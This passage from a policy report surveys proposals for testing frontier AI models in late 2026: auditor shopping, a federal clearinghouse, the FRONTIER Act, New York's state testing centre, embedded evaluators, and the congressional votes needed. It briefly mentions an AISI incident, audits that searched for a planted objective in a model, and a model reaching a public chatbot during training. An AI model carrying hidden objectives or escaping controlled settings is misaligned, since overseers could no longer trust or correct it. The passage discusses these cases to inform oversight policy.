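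eWeek also points out that such a law would have to say whether testers examine the model alone or the model together with the tools, passwords and internet access that customers will give it. AISI's incident in July began with internet access that a test of the bare model wouldn't have included. The government's plans in October were narrower. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it would amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting and review of serious AI incidents and near misses.

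### Who chooses the auditor

Developers that have to hire an auditor can shop around for a lenient one. Suppose five auditors find 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30% of serious faults. If a developer has 20 models with one serious fault each and sends them all to the weakest auditor, 14 faults stay hidden. If each model goes to an auditor at random, about 7 do. Random assignment also gives auditors less reason to be lenient, because leniency no longer wins them clients.

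Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to party politics.

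That reasoning also counts against the proposal, since politicians could pressure a federal clearinghouse too. Joining would also be voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad audit could stay out, although customers might notice if all its rivals had joined. The FRONTIER Act would make auditing compulsory for the largest developers but let each one choose its verifier from the licensed firms. As a safeguard, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report to Congress each year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry.

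### Testers in the states and inside the companies

On 10 November 2026, New York launched what Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls the first state-run AI testing programme. More than 80 scientists will contribute to a centre at Binghamton University, with computing power from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. The scientists will study whether AI systems are safe, whether people can manipulate them and whether they endanger privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

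The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. This limits its testing of safeguards less than its measurement of abilities, because outsiders can attack a model once it is on sale, but measuring abilities requires a version without safeguards. A state law, the RAISE Act, will help a little from January 2027, when large developers must start publishing their safety plans and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours, though it won't give the centre unreleased models. But the centre doesn't need a developer's goodwill or the White House's permission, so it has little to lose by publishing bad news.

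Outside evaluators who work inside a developer would have the opposite strengths. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could see training data, which enabled some of the teams that searched for a planted objective in 2025 to find it. They could also watch models that customers never receive, such as the one that reached a public chatbot during training.

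But a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, and evaluators who work beside its staff for months may start to see problems the way the staff do. A developer will probably also want the confidentiality that banks get from their examiners. If the evaluators can't publish, the public will know only that they are there, and may find that reassuring. The promise would be worth more if the evaluators could report serious faults to a regulator without the company's consent, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could.

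### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

| Proposal | Who would test | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Putting CAISI into law | CAISI | A House committee advanced a bill in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private firms | Introduced in July, now under revision |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Introduced on 10 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Unspecified outside reviewers | Outline published on 19 November |
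| Senator Cantwell's framework | Government and outside groups | Principles published in October, no bill |
| Federation of American Scientists' two plans | Accredited auditors, federally funded research centres | Proposals only |
| Compulsory testing in Britain | AISI | Government undecided |
| New York's centre | University researchers | Launched on 10 November |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Promised in September |

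The FRONTIER Act had the widest range of supporters and critics. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would override state laws and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill as introduced would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic risks, a provision its sponsors aimed at laws like the RAISE Act. New York could still have run its centre, but it would probably have had less to study.

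OpenAI wants something similar. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June proposal would write the substance of several state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI. A single national standard would be simpler for developers, but their main tester would be CAISI, which has published nothing on an American model since 2024. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) give a different reason for federal control, that AI is central to national security and foreign relations.

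There is a good argument for having several testers. In June the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, said that states should share in enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Her revised version goes further in that direction and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though she hadn't released its text by 26 November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

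The SAFE AI Act takes the same approach to state laws. One of its sponsors, Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, wants "an outside set of eyes" on developers' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell wants continuous testing by government and outside groups. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs her committee, would like "independent judges" of AI safety but also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

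Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for compulsory testing, the bill would need four Republican votes in the Senate. If Trump, who has so far insisted on voluntary testing, vetoed it, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

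Wiblin worries that sponsors would have to weaken a bill to win that many votes. For a testing law, a weak compromise could do more harm than no law. Legislators could keep the compulsory government test, which voters like, and drop the duty to publish, the outside assessors and the funding. Every new model would then go on sale after an official test, and customers would have more reason than now to think somebody had found it safe.
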